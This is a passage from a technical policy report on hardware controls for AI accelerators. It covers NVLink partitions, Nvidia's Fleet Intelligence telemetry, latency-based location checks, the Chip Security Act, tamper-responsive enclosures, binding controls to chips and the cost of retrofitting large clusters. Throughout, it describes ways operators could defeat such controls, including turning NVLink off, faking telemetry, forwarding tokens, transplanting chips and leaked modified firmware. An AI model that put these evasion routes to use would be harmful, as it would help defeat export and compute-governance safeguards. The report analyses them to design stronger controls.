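If Fabric Manager isn't running, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs, normally stop with an error that the system is not yet initialized. This software safeguard could serve as a license check, but the server's administrator can bypass it by turning NVLink off in the driver, after which the accelerators work separately.

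Cloud companies use the same software to divide a server among customers. An eight-GPU H100 board can have one partition of eight accelerators, two of four, four of two, or eight of one, as well as some mixtures. The switches don't carry data between partitions. A customer who rents a single accelerator gets no NVLink connection to the others but can otherwise use the chip normally.

An operator can set up these partitions but can also remove them, so to make them a governance control, Nvidia would have to change the switch firmware to accept only routing tables signed by a verifier. The partition would then work like the list of approved devices that Petrie and Aarne propose for network cards, but inside the rack.

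### Smaller partitions and what they leave possible

Partitions could help close the biggest gap in controls on network cards, which is the work a rack can do on its own. If the verifier allowed partitions of at most eight accelerators, each could do only a ninth of what a whole GB200 rack can do in 90 days:

```
5.6 × 10^23 / 9 ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 operations
```

Such a partition would need about 145 days to reach a threshold of 10^23 operations, while the whole rack would need 16. A job that needed more accelerators would have to send data between partitions through the network cards, where an interlock could count or block it.

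The limit would also slow permitted work. Companies buy an NVL72 largely because 72 accelerators can share one large model over fast links, and many would object to splitting it into nine partitions. A regulator might require small partitions only for operators without a license for large jobs.

The partitions would also leave some data routes open. Each tray in a GB200 rack has two host CPUs, each linked directly to two accelerators. Software could pass data among the tray's four accelerators through the CPUs without using a switch, so it would be hard to use partitions to enforce a limit below four accelerators. In an H100 server, accelerators outside a partition can exchange data over PCIe at about a seventh of NVLink's speed.

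The verifier would also have to protect every switch tray. In a GB200 rack, each accelerator has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, and each of the nine trays holds two of those chips. If an operator took control of one tray, it might carry a ninth of the NVLink traffic, or 0.2 terabytes per second for each accelerator. This is as much as a Blackwell Ultra's network card can carry.

An accelerator with no connection to any other could still run a large model. An H100 running for 90 days at 40 percent of its capacity would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations, far too few to train a frontier model, but running a finished model takes much less computation. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 3's 405 billion parameters would take up about 203 gigabytes at four bits each. One isolated chip could therefore hold the whole model and answer questions with it, though perhaps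 less accurately because of the compression.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program already reports on accelerators in other companies' data centers. An agent on the host CPU sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows customers the condition of their machines. According to Nvidia, the agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors. It also monitors the host's processor, disk, network, drivers and InfiniBand connections. It uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1 percent of the CPU's time.

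These readings resemble the ones Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training, so Nvidia or a regulator might be able to build a similar detector if the agent took readings often enough. The operator could fake these readings too. Customers might object, since their supplier could learn from the readings how busy their chips are.

The agent can also have each accelerator attest to its firmware, and Nvidia checks the result daily or on demand. However, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 can run the agent without attestation, so the evidence is weaker for many accelerators already in data centers.

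### How it could establish a location

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", each representing a physical site or a cloud location. TechSpot describes a dashboard that shows where the customer's GPUs are. Nvidia says a test version of the agent added a way to set the zone on the agent itself. Zone labels are useful for managing equipment, but an operator that wants to hide a chip could mislabel it.

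While developing the software in late 2025, Nvidia described a stronger method based on the time a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away:

```
200 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km
```

China's southernmost province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so this reply would rule out China. A slow reply would prove little, because network congestion can delay messages from a nearby chip. The method is also much less useful near a border, where the permitted and forbidden locations may be only a few kilometers apart.

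A location test works only if the accelerator itself signs the reply. Otherwise, an operator could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for chips in China. Fleet Intelligence lacks attestation on Hopper, which is a serious problem for any location test on those chips. Even with a valid signature, the test locates only the chip that answered and gives no information about another chip whose owner has removed the agent.

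### Reporting without a switch

Fleet Intelligence cannot block a job or turn off an accelerator. Nvidia describes its agent as read-only. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs even if the service showed they were in China. An administrator can also uninstall the agent like any other package on the server.

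Nvidia can still respond to missing reports by inspecting the site or refusing to sell the customer more chips. It began to use its commercial position this way in November 2026, when it required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

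On November 30, Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require the service for "non-US Neocloud providers", which specialize in renting out AI chips. The aim is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

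Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is quick progress for a product introduced in 2025, but Meta has 83,000 accelerators at one site. The requirement also leaves out US cloud companies, and Nvidia announced no date or penalty. An operator has a good reason to comply if it depends on Nvidia for its next order, but much less reason if it bought its chips through a reseller and doesn't expect to buy more.

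### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

US law may soon require a tracking mechanism for exported chips under the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed that bill as of December 4. Two related measures would go with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

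The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirement in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing. Foster's account is secondhand, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes it more believable.

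The bill would allow a mechanism outside the chip. The Senate version defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a more detailed version for the House defense bill in June. It lists site audits, statements from reliable companies and location pings as acceptable methods, and lets the Commerce Department approve others. An agent on a BMC or a network card could qualify if it gave reliable evidence that the product had not gone to a forbidden destination.

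Huizenga's version covers computers as well as chips, so it suits a control on the server. It excludes switch chips, so an NVLink switch would not need a tracking mechanism of its own. Nvidia could still use the switch to help track accelerators.

The proposal is much less suitable for limiting what a chip computes. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that disables a chip outside an approved area) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. It wouldn't forbid companies from offering such features, and it would preserve the government's other export-control powers. But a regulator would need other legal authority to require licenses for large training runs.

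The proposal also exempts chips in the United States and applies only when a product is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so an accelerator that stayed where it was would not need a retrofit. It could therefore create a market for external controls on new exports while leaving most installed clusters unchanged.

Huizenga's version sets long deadlines. If it became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until about July 2027 to recommend mechanisms and until December 2027 to require them. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until late 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give an operator time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

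Huizenga's version is weaker than the committee's in at least one other way. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, would require the Commerce Department to include reports of tampering in its final rule, while Huizenga's says the rule "may include" them. This difference could matter more than the choice of hardware for a control outside the chip, because removal of the control may be the only sign of a violation.

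Location tracking would also not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a permitted country and using them over the internet, since every chip could still pass its location test. The AI Overwatch Act addresses this kind of access, and Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. Those rules depend on knowing who the customer is, which neither a ping nor a serial number shows.

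### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's control over its firmware is useful to a regulator for the same reason that it worries foreign customers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely.

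Nvidia denied the allegation within days, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have had other reasons, including support for China's own chipmakers, but the dispute shows that even a proposal for remote control can affect sales.

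Nvidia's security argument is strong against a secret off-switch with a single key, because anyone who stole the key could shut down data centers around the world. It is weaker against a public license system in which several parties must approve changes, and weaker still against Fleet Intelligence, whose agent has public source code and only sends readings. But a customer who inspects that agent learns little about the firmware inside the accelerator.

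A foreign government might also worry that Nvidia could sign a future firmware update that disables accelerators, perhaps under orders from the US government. The operator would normally have to install the update, and one that expected it could keep the old version. Nvidia can therefore get new controls to cooperative customers quickly, but it has no easy way to impose them on chips that a hostile operator already has.

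For an international agreement, Nvidia would probably have to share control of the relevant signatures, as in the earlier example with five key holders. It would also need to let other states inspect more of its firmware than it does now. Domestic regulators might accept Nvidia as the only signer, but they would then depend on a company that earns money from the operators it monitors.

### Accelerators from other companies

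None of these controls would cover a cluster built entirely from another company's chips. Google connects its TPUs with its own network, and Amazon does the same for its Trainium chips. Both manage their own servers, so a regulator would need separate arrangements with each. Amazon has announced that Trainium4 will support NVLink, which may give Nvidia a small part in future Amazon systems but would not give it control of the Trainium chip or its firmware.

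The Chip Security Act would apply more broadly than Nvidia's program because it defines covered products by export classification, not by maker. Google or Amazon chips that met the definition would need a security mechanism when exported. Neither covers Huawei, whose CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend accelerators with Huawei's own links and switches, so a Chinese operator can build a large cluster without any Nvidia firmware.

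## Tying an external control to the accelerator it governs

If an accelerator works normally without its control, an operator can move it to a server that has no control, where nobody meters its work or checks its license. The opposite problem is false presence, in which a genuine control keeps sending correctly signed reports after its accelerators have been removed.

An external control needs a binding, a mechanism that makes the accelerator unusable, or its misuse visible, if the two are separated. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from an accelerator than built-in hardware. It may also need extra supply-chain security, since someone could divert accelerators between manufacture and retrofitting.

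### Serial numbers and dummy servers

US prosecutors say they have found a large case of false presence. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege the defendants diverted large numbers of these servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to pass the manufacturer's audit. Before a later government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Fortune (2026) identifies one defendant as a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

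Serial-number pairing replaces the sticker with an electronic check. At startup, the control compares the accelerator's serial number with the one on record. The control's maker can usually add this check without the chipmaker's help, and a dummy server would fail it. But a copied serial number would pass, and the real accelerator would still work elsewhere.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter version, component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and won't work in an unfamiliar combination. This requires the chipmaker to put the check in the accelerator's own firmware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card already has a similar check, which at startup compares the card's device ID with one inside the chip. Tom's Hardware describes how a technician converted a card despite this check, by moving the chip to a new circuit board and loading leaked, modified firmware.

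### Attestation between the control and the accelerator

With attestation, the control could challenge the accelerator to prove its identity every few minutes. A copied serial number would not pass this check, and the control would soon detect that the accelerator had been removed. This requires the chipmaker to have given the accelerator a suitable key and a way to respond to the challenge.

An attacker who extracted the key could load it into another device and pass that device off as the accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, notes that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. A verifier therefore can't assume the key would be safe from an operator with a laboratory.

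An operator could also leave the control in place and forward its requests to an accelerator in another building. The control could check for this by timing the responses, as in the location method Nvidia described. A response within one microsecond must come from less than 100 meters away, but computing an ordinary digital signature takes much longer. The accelerator would therefore need a special circuit for fast responses, which existing chips probably lack.

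Even perfect attestation would not stop an accelerator from working after it was moved to another server. It would reveal that the accelerator was missing, which might deter a covert adversary but not an overt one. The operator could also claim that a missing accelerator had broken and been scrapped, so the verifier would need to inspect or collect failed accelerators.

### Firmware that needs a fresh token

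The accelerator's firmware could instead require regular permission from the control. This would work roughly as follows:

1. When technicians install the control, the accelerator's firmware stores the control's public key.
2. The accelerator generates a random number and sends it to the control.
3. If the operator's license is valid, the control signs the number together with the accelerator's ID. This signed message is the token.
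4. The accelerator checks the token and runs for another ten minutes. If no new token arrives in that time, it stops.

An accelerator moved to an ordinary server would stop within ten minutes. The random number and the accelerator's ID prevent token reuse, as in Petrie's licenses.

An operator could still forward tokens over a network to an accelerator elsewhere. The control could stop that accelerator by withholding tokens, but its power and traffic readings might come from a decoy. The operator could also defeat the system by stealing the control's private key or obtaining firmware without the check. The RTX 4090 conversions show that modified firmware can leak, although data-center accelerators may have stronger protection.

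The chipmaker would have to write and sign the firmware and make the accelerator reject older versions. An operator could still avoid the requirement by never installing the update.

This method is still a retrofit, because it needs no new chip design and could work on accelerators already in use. But it is only partly external, because the accelerator enforces the rule by stopping. A chipmaker willing to add this check could also put the whole licensing system in the accelerator's firmware, as Petrie proposed, and do without the external control.

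Keeping part of the system outside the chip still has advantages. An external control can observe a server's network traffic, outsiders can inspect its design, and several states can share its signing keys. The chipmaker would supply only a small check that rarely needs to change. This seems a sensible compromise, though the verifier would still depend on the chipmaker.

### Dependence on the data path

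An interlock can bind an accelerator without a token if the accelerator needs the data passing through the interlock to do useful work. In Petrie and Aarne's encrypted clusters, approved network cards share session keys only with each other, so an accelerator moved to a server with an ordinary card could not read data from the cluster it left. This design requires the network card's maker to cooperate, but not necessarily the accelerator's designer.

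The weakness is that an operator could move 1,000 accelerators together to servers with ordinary network cards, where they could exchange data with each other as before. They would lose access only to the old cluster and to any data encrypted with its keys. The binding would be stronger on a board with built-in network cards, such as Nvidia's HGX B300, but Nvidia would then have to supply the interlock's firmware.

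Jobs that fit inside one rack could also bypass the network card, unless the accelerator and interlock shared an enclosure that blocked every other route.

### Seals and cameras

The simplest enclosure is tamper-evident, so the verifier checks only whether someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centers typically already have cameras. Such an enclosure probably doesn't need a battery or a way to disable the chip, and its maker may not need the chipmaker's help.

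An attacker could defeat a seal by opening it and restoring it convincingly. Some Cold War seals were apparently vulnerable to this, but doing it undetected across much of a data center would probably be difficult. Suppose an operator opened 1 percent of its enclosures and inspectors examined 300 at random. If they always recognized a damaged seal, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they noticed only half of the damaged seals, the chance would fall to about 78 percent. The verifier would also need cameras whose recordings the operator couldn't replace.

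### Meshes and keys made from the enclosure

A tamper-responsive enclosure monitors its walls and responds when someone breaks through them. One design has a long electrical conductor folded back and forth inside the walls. Drilling through the conductor changes its capacitance, the amount of charge it can store per volt. Other designs measure the resistance of a wire mesh or how radio waves travel inside the box. Sensors can also detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage.

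These sensors need power even when the server is off. A battery could supply it, but it would have to last through shipping and storage. Otherwise an attacker could wait for it to run down and then open the enclosure.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this dependence on a battery. Small manufacturing variations give every mesh slightly different electrical properties. At startup, a circuit measures these properties and derives a secret key from them. If someone has damaged the mesh, the circuit can't produce the right key. While the server is running, the same circuit can monitor the mesh for tampering and erase the key if it detects any.

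Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. Active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker might also read the key from the circuit's wires while the key is in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those wires where an attacker couldn't reach them without first destroying the mesh.

The key ties the accelerator to the external control only if the accelerator needs something encrypted with that key. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware or calibration settings, which would probably require the chipmaker's cooperation. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware might be able to use it on every accelerator, and a single employee of the chipmaker could leak a copy.

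### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing keys is enough to protect confidential data, but it may leave the accelerator usable. To enforce a rule on future workloads, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can disconnect the control.

One method charges large capacitors during normal operation and discharges them into the chip when the sensors detect an intrusion, permanently damaging it. Petrie and Aarne consider this suitable for retrofits because it doesn't require changes to the accelerator's main die. The enclosure's designer might still need the chipmaker's help to find connections where the voltage would reliably destroy the chip.

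Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, offer a more controlled method. A chipmaker could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip and design the chip to stop working if they were connected, but could not add them to existing accelerators. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive material that burns the chip when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

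False alarms could make any of these methods expensive. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its accelerator once every 100 years on average, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would lose 160 a year. Erasing a key that the verifier could restore would cause less damage, but restoring it would require a procedure that attackers couldn't use.

### Removing the heat

Small security devices have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because one chip can produce 1,200 watts of heat. A wall between the chip and its cooling plate must therefore be very thin and conduct heat well. Suppose the wall is a tenth of a millimeter thick and all the heat passes through an area of 16 square centimeters. The temperature difference across it would be:

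```
heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

plastic: 1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.25 × 0.0016) = 300 °C
copper:  1,200 × 0.0001 / (400 × 0.0016)  ≈ 0.2 °C
```

An ordinary plastic film would make the chip far too hot. Solid copper would carry heat well enough, but a sensing mesh needs insulation between its conductors, so the designer would have to find a material that insulates electrically and still carries heat well.

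A larger enclosure can contain both the chip and its cooling plate. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a wall of metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall with similar protection, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. With the closed loop, no coolant would cross the wall, but power and network connections still would.

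### Chip, tray, rack or building

A smaller enclosure requires more detailed work but exposes fewer accelerators if an attacker opens it. The table compares enclosure sizes for 16,000 accelerators in Nvidia's GB300 racks, which use Blackwell Ultra chips. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 2 percent of accelerators fail each year.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Enclosures needed | NVLink and network traffic leaving, per accelerator | Chance that at least one fails within a year |
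|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 16,000 | 2 TB/s | 2% |
| Compute tray | 4 | 4,000 | 2 TB/s | 8% |
| Rack | 72 | about 220 | 0.2 TB/s | 77% |
| Building | 16,000 | 1 | Only traffic leaving the site | Almost certain |

An enclosure around a chip or tray leaves the NVLink connections exposed, so the accelerators would ideally encrypt that traffic. An enclosure around the whole rack protects those connections and leaves only the slower network traffic outside. It could also match the standard dimensions of existing racks, which would make it easier to retrofit.

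The disadvantage is that one repair would open the enclosure around all 72 accelerators, unless the rack had spares. If the rack needed only 64 working accelerators, the chance of more than eight failing in three years would be about 2.5 percent at the same failure rate. Cables, pumps and network cards would also fail, so technicians would probably need access more often than accelerator failures alone would require.

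Eight spares for every 64 working accelerators would increase the number of chips by 12.5 percent. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 percent cost increase in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it and 20 percent with strong support from senior leaders. Spares also suit Nvidia's racks better than Google's TPU clusters, because one failed chip in a grid of TPUs disrupts the routes between the others.

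A secure building is the easiest boundary to put around existing equipment. Thiergart and colleagues' draft calls for entrances that stop one person from following another inside, and for two-person supervision in sensitive areas. These measures protect an AI company from intruders and dishonest employees. If the company itself were the adversary, the guards and camera operators would have to work for the verifier or a jointly trusted organization.

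Combining several boundaries could help even if each had weaknesses. For example, a guarded rack would make it harder to bring in the tools needed to open a chip-sized enclosure.

### The record of the best existing enclosures

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and level 4 is its highest rating. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating on sale as of April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their protections, so outsiders can't easily judge how much skill or money an attack would require.

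This record is encouraging, but those devices protect small cryptographic processors. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that nobody has extensively tested these methods on high-performance AI chips. Cooling openings and many connections could introduce weaknesses that a small sealed processor doesn't have.

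Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures but don't know how much each additional device would cost to open. At a hypothetical $10,000 per enclosure, opening a large cluster's 16,000 chip-sized enclosures would cost $160 million, but opening about 220 rack-sized ones would cost only $2.2 million. Each rack enclosure would therefore need to be much harder to open to provide the same protection.

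### What repair workshops can already do

China's repair trade is evidence of the skills available to someone trying to separate an accelerator from its control. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report, says about a dozen small companies were repairing restricted Nvidia AI chips, mainly H100s but also A100s and others. One Shenzhen company repaired up to 500 chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. A second could repair up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of the chip's original price.

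In just under two years, those two companies together could service as many accelerators as Meta's Llama 3 cluster contained. One had a test room for 256 servers. Their work included diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory. This shows that skilled technicians were available in useful numbers, but the report describes repairs, not transplants to new boards.

Workshops transplant gaming chips onto new circuit boards. For the RTX 4090, technicians remove the main chip and its separate memory chips, then solder them onto a board with room for twice as much memory. The board comes in a kit that costs about $142, and 12 additional memory chips at $24 each bring the total to about $430, excluding the original card and labor. The finished card has 48 gigabytes of memory and sells in China for around $3,320, according to Tom's Hardware.

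Workshops have since moved to the newer RTX 5090. TechRadar describes a factory transferring the card's chip and memory to boards designed for server racks. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) cites an October estimate of thousands of conversions a day. That estimate rests on leaked footage, so it is much less certain than the existence of the trade.

These conversions also matter for AI training. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have found they can train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. A binding limited to data-center modules would not cover such clusters.

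If a control damages or locks only the circuit board, a technician may be able to bypass it by moving the working accelerator chip to another board. To prevent the chip from being used there, the control must depend on a key or check inside the chip, or destroy the chip when someone opens the enclosure.

### Data-center modules and complete racks

An operator could move an H100 governed only by its server's BMC into a compatible server without the governance agent. Lenovo's repair instructions treat the GPU and its heat sink as one replaceable part that fits into sockets on the baseboard, so technicians can move the whole module without soldering. The procedure calls for two people and lifting equipment, but it is much simpler than transferring a bare chip.

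Moving the chip within that module to a new board would be harder. TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array* identifies the H100's advanced package, which holds the processor and memory together, unlike a gaming card's separate chips. Solder balls underneath connect the package to the board. A workshop might be able to move the complete package if the new board provided suitable power and connections, but adding or replacing memory inside it would require much more specialized work.

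Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found repair shops salvaging chips from dead boards of restricted GPUs. Restricted GPUs include some gaming cards, so this doesn't establish that workshops routinely transplant H100 packages. The evidence that H100 modules can be moved is much stronger, since the server maker explains how to do it.

Prices suggest how much work a seller could afford. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million. For an eight-GPU server, that is $425,000 per accelerator, including its share of the other equipment. The Shenzhen company's repair fee of $1,400 to $2,800 was less than 1 percent of that. Older accelerators also remain valuable. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports prices of up to $82,000 for five-year-old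 A100 servers. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that an old or broken accelerator is permanently out of use.

Individual Blackwell accelerators are harder to move out of an NVL72 because they share circuit boards with CPUs and depend on the rack for power, cooling and NVLink. An operator would more likely move a whole tray or replace its control board. A tray removed from the rack would lose its fast connections to the other trays, but its four accelerators could still work together.

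Complete racks can move too. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that equipment installed at a Chinese data center included a GB300 NVL72 rack. Bonifacic (2026) writes in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* that Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. These reports are evidence that restricted racks reach China, but they don't show whether workshops there can transplant the chips inside them.

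Someone could move a sealed rack to another country with its enclosure and control intact. The control could still limit the rack's computation if the rack needed regular licenses to run. But the unbroken seal would not show that the rack had moved, so a rule on location would need a separate check.

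## Installing the controls in clusters that already run

An operator with 100,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 servers to change, with 12,500 BMCs and 100,000 training-network cards.

The same accelerators would fill about 1,389 NVL72 racks, with about 25,000 compute trays, 12,500 switch trays and 11,100 power shelves. GB200 racks would still hold 100,000 training-network cards, one per accelerator.

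### Parts, labor and downtime

A firmware change needs no new parts, but it interrupts work. In an example from NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*, updating the BMC of a GB200 tray takes 13 minutes. The BMC doesn't have enough memory for a second package, so the administrator must cut and restore the tray's power before updating the accelerators, and again afterwards. NVIDIA's estimates for a switch tray add up to about 39 minutes if every component needs an update. Administrators can update both kinds of tray at the same time, according to NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays*.

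The table compares this with three hardware changes, under the following assumptions:

- One technician takes 15 minutes to replace a control board or a network card.
- After a hardware change, the server or tray needs another hour for shutdown, restart and testing. A firmware change takes one hour in total.
- The other trays in a rack keep working while one is out.
- One gateway at the site boundary serves 4,000 accelerators. Two technicians install it in an eight-hour day while spare links carry its traffic.
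- The new parts fit, and the server makers continue to honor their warranties.

| Change | New parts (servers / racks) | Hands-on labor (servers / racks) | Accelerator-hours lost (servers / racks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | None | Almost none | 100,000 / 100,000 |
| Plug-in control board | 12,500 / 25,000 | 3,125 / 6,250 hours | 125,000 / 125,000 |
| Training-network cards | 100,000 / 100,000 | 25,000 / 25,000 hours | 300,000 / 200,000 |
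| Site-boundary gateway | 25 / 25 | 400 / 400 hours | None |

Even the slowest option would lose only as much computing time as shutting down the whole cluster for three hours. Fifty technicians working 40 hours a week could replace the cards in 12,500 servers in about 12.5 weeks, with around 75 servers out of use at any moment. At an assumed $2,000 per card and $100 per hour of labor, the cards would cost $200 million and the labor $2.5 million.

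The gateway is by far the easiest to install, but it covers only data that crosses the site boundary. The labor estimate leaves out the search for hidden cables and radios.

### Changing a cluster while it works

Large operators already update their clusters a few servers at a time. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", which take a small group of servers out of use, install all pending updates and return the group to work before moving on to the next. Meta updates about 50 different components this way and guarantees that each server is maintained within a set time. A governance update could go out in the same rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that firmware and operating-system upgrades interrupted training at least once a day, but Meta still achieved more than 90 percent effective training time.

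During such a rollout, the cluster contains both old and new parts. This matters little for a BMC agent that only sends reports. But network cards that encrypt training traffic can't exchange encrypted traffic with ordinary cards, so the operator would have to either leave encryption off until the last card was in place or split the cluster in two. On the 12-week schedule, a verifier might have to wait until the end for the control to have any effect.

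A successful trial on a few servers wouldn't prove that the control works at full scale. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a storage bottleneck in a cluster of 63 B200 servers. It appeared when about 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. A governance card that was slightly too slow could cause similar trouble by holding up the whole training job.

### Finding parts that fit

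A standard card is useful only where the server has a standard slot. Lenovo's GB300 tray has a PCIe slot for a BlueField-3 card, and another company's card might work in that slot. The ConnectX-8 chips that carry training traffic are on separate I/O boards, two per tray, according to Lenovo's firmware instructions. Replacing those boards would mean installing about 50,000 boards instead of 100,000 cards, but a supplier would first have to design a board that matched Nvidia's connections.

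Firmware also varies between versions of the same machine. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* warns that packages for its DGX SuperPOD clusters differ from those for the GB200 reference design. In AWS's racks, a governance supplier would have to work with Nitro cards, whose firmware only AWS can sign. A control for the NVL72 would therefore need several versions, each tested separately.

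Cooling can add another round of testing. In a separate article, Meta (2024) says it raised the power of its H100s to 700 watts but had no time to replace the air cooling. It had to validate the server again because of the mechanical and thermal changes. A board that blocked airflow would probably require similar work. In a liquid-cooled rack, technicians may have to disconnect coolant lines to remove a tray, and a hot new card may need its own cold plate.

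The operator would also need a written agreement on warranties, because a server maker could refuse to repair machines that contain another company's parts. It would need spare governance cards too. If 2 percent failed each year, the cluster would need 2,000 replacements. An operator that ran out would have to leave accelerators idle or install ordinary cards, so the verifier would need to set a rule for such shortages in advance.

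### How often a large cluster breaks

Repairs are a bigger obstacle than installation because they never stop. Meta's 466 interruptions in 54 days included 47 planned ones. Of the other 419, about 78 percent had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have:

```
419 / 54 × 100,000 / 16,384 ≈ 47 unexpected interruptions a day
```

That is one every 30 minutes. Newer data come from Lablup and from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Meta engineers.

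| Source of the rate | What was counted | At 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 47 a day, one every 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 29 a day, one every 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | Failures | 80 a day, one every 18 minutes |
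| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 a day, one every 23 minutes |

The second row assumes eight GPUs per server. Its rate differs from Meta's own estimate in the third row, perhaps because clusters that span several buildings fail more often or because the two figures count different events. Lablup's rate comes from only 17 failures. Still, all four rates imply dozens of failures a day.

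Broader definitions of failure give much higher counts. ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs but still achieved 97 percent effective training time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Most of those failures evidently did little harm.

*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average. That lifetime implies about 55 link failures a day. Switches and cables caused only 5.3 percent of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data, which would be roughly two to four a day at this scale, so the assumed lifetime is probably too short.

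### Repairing sealed servers

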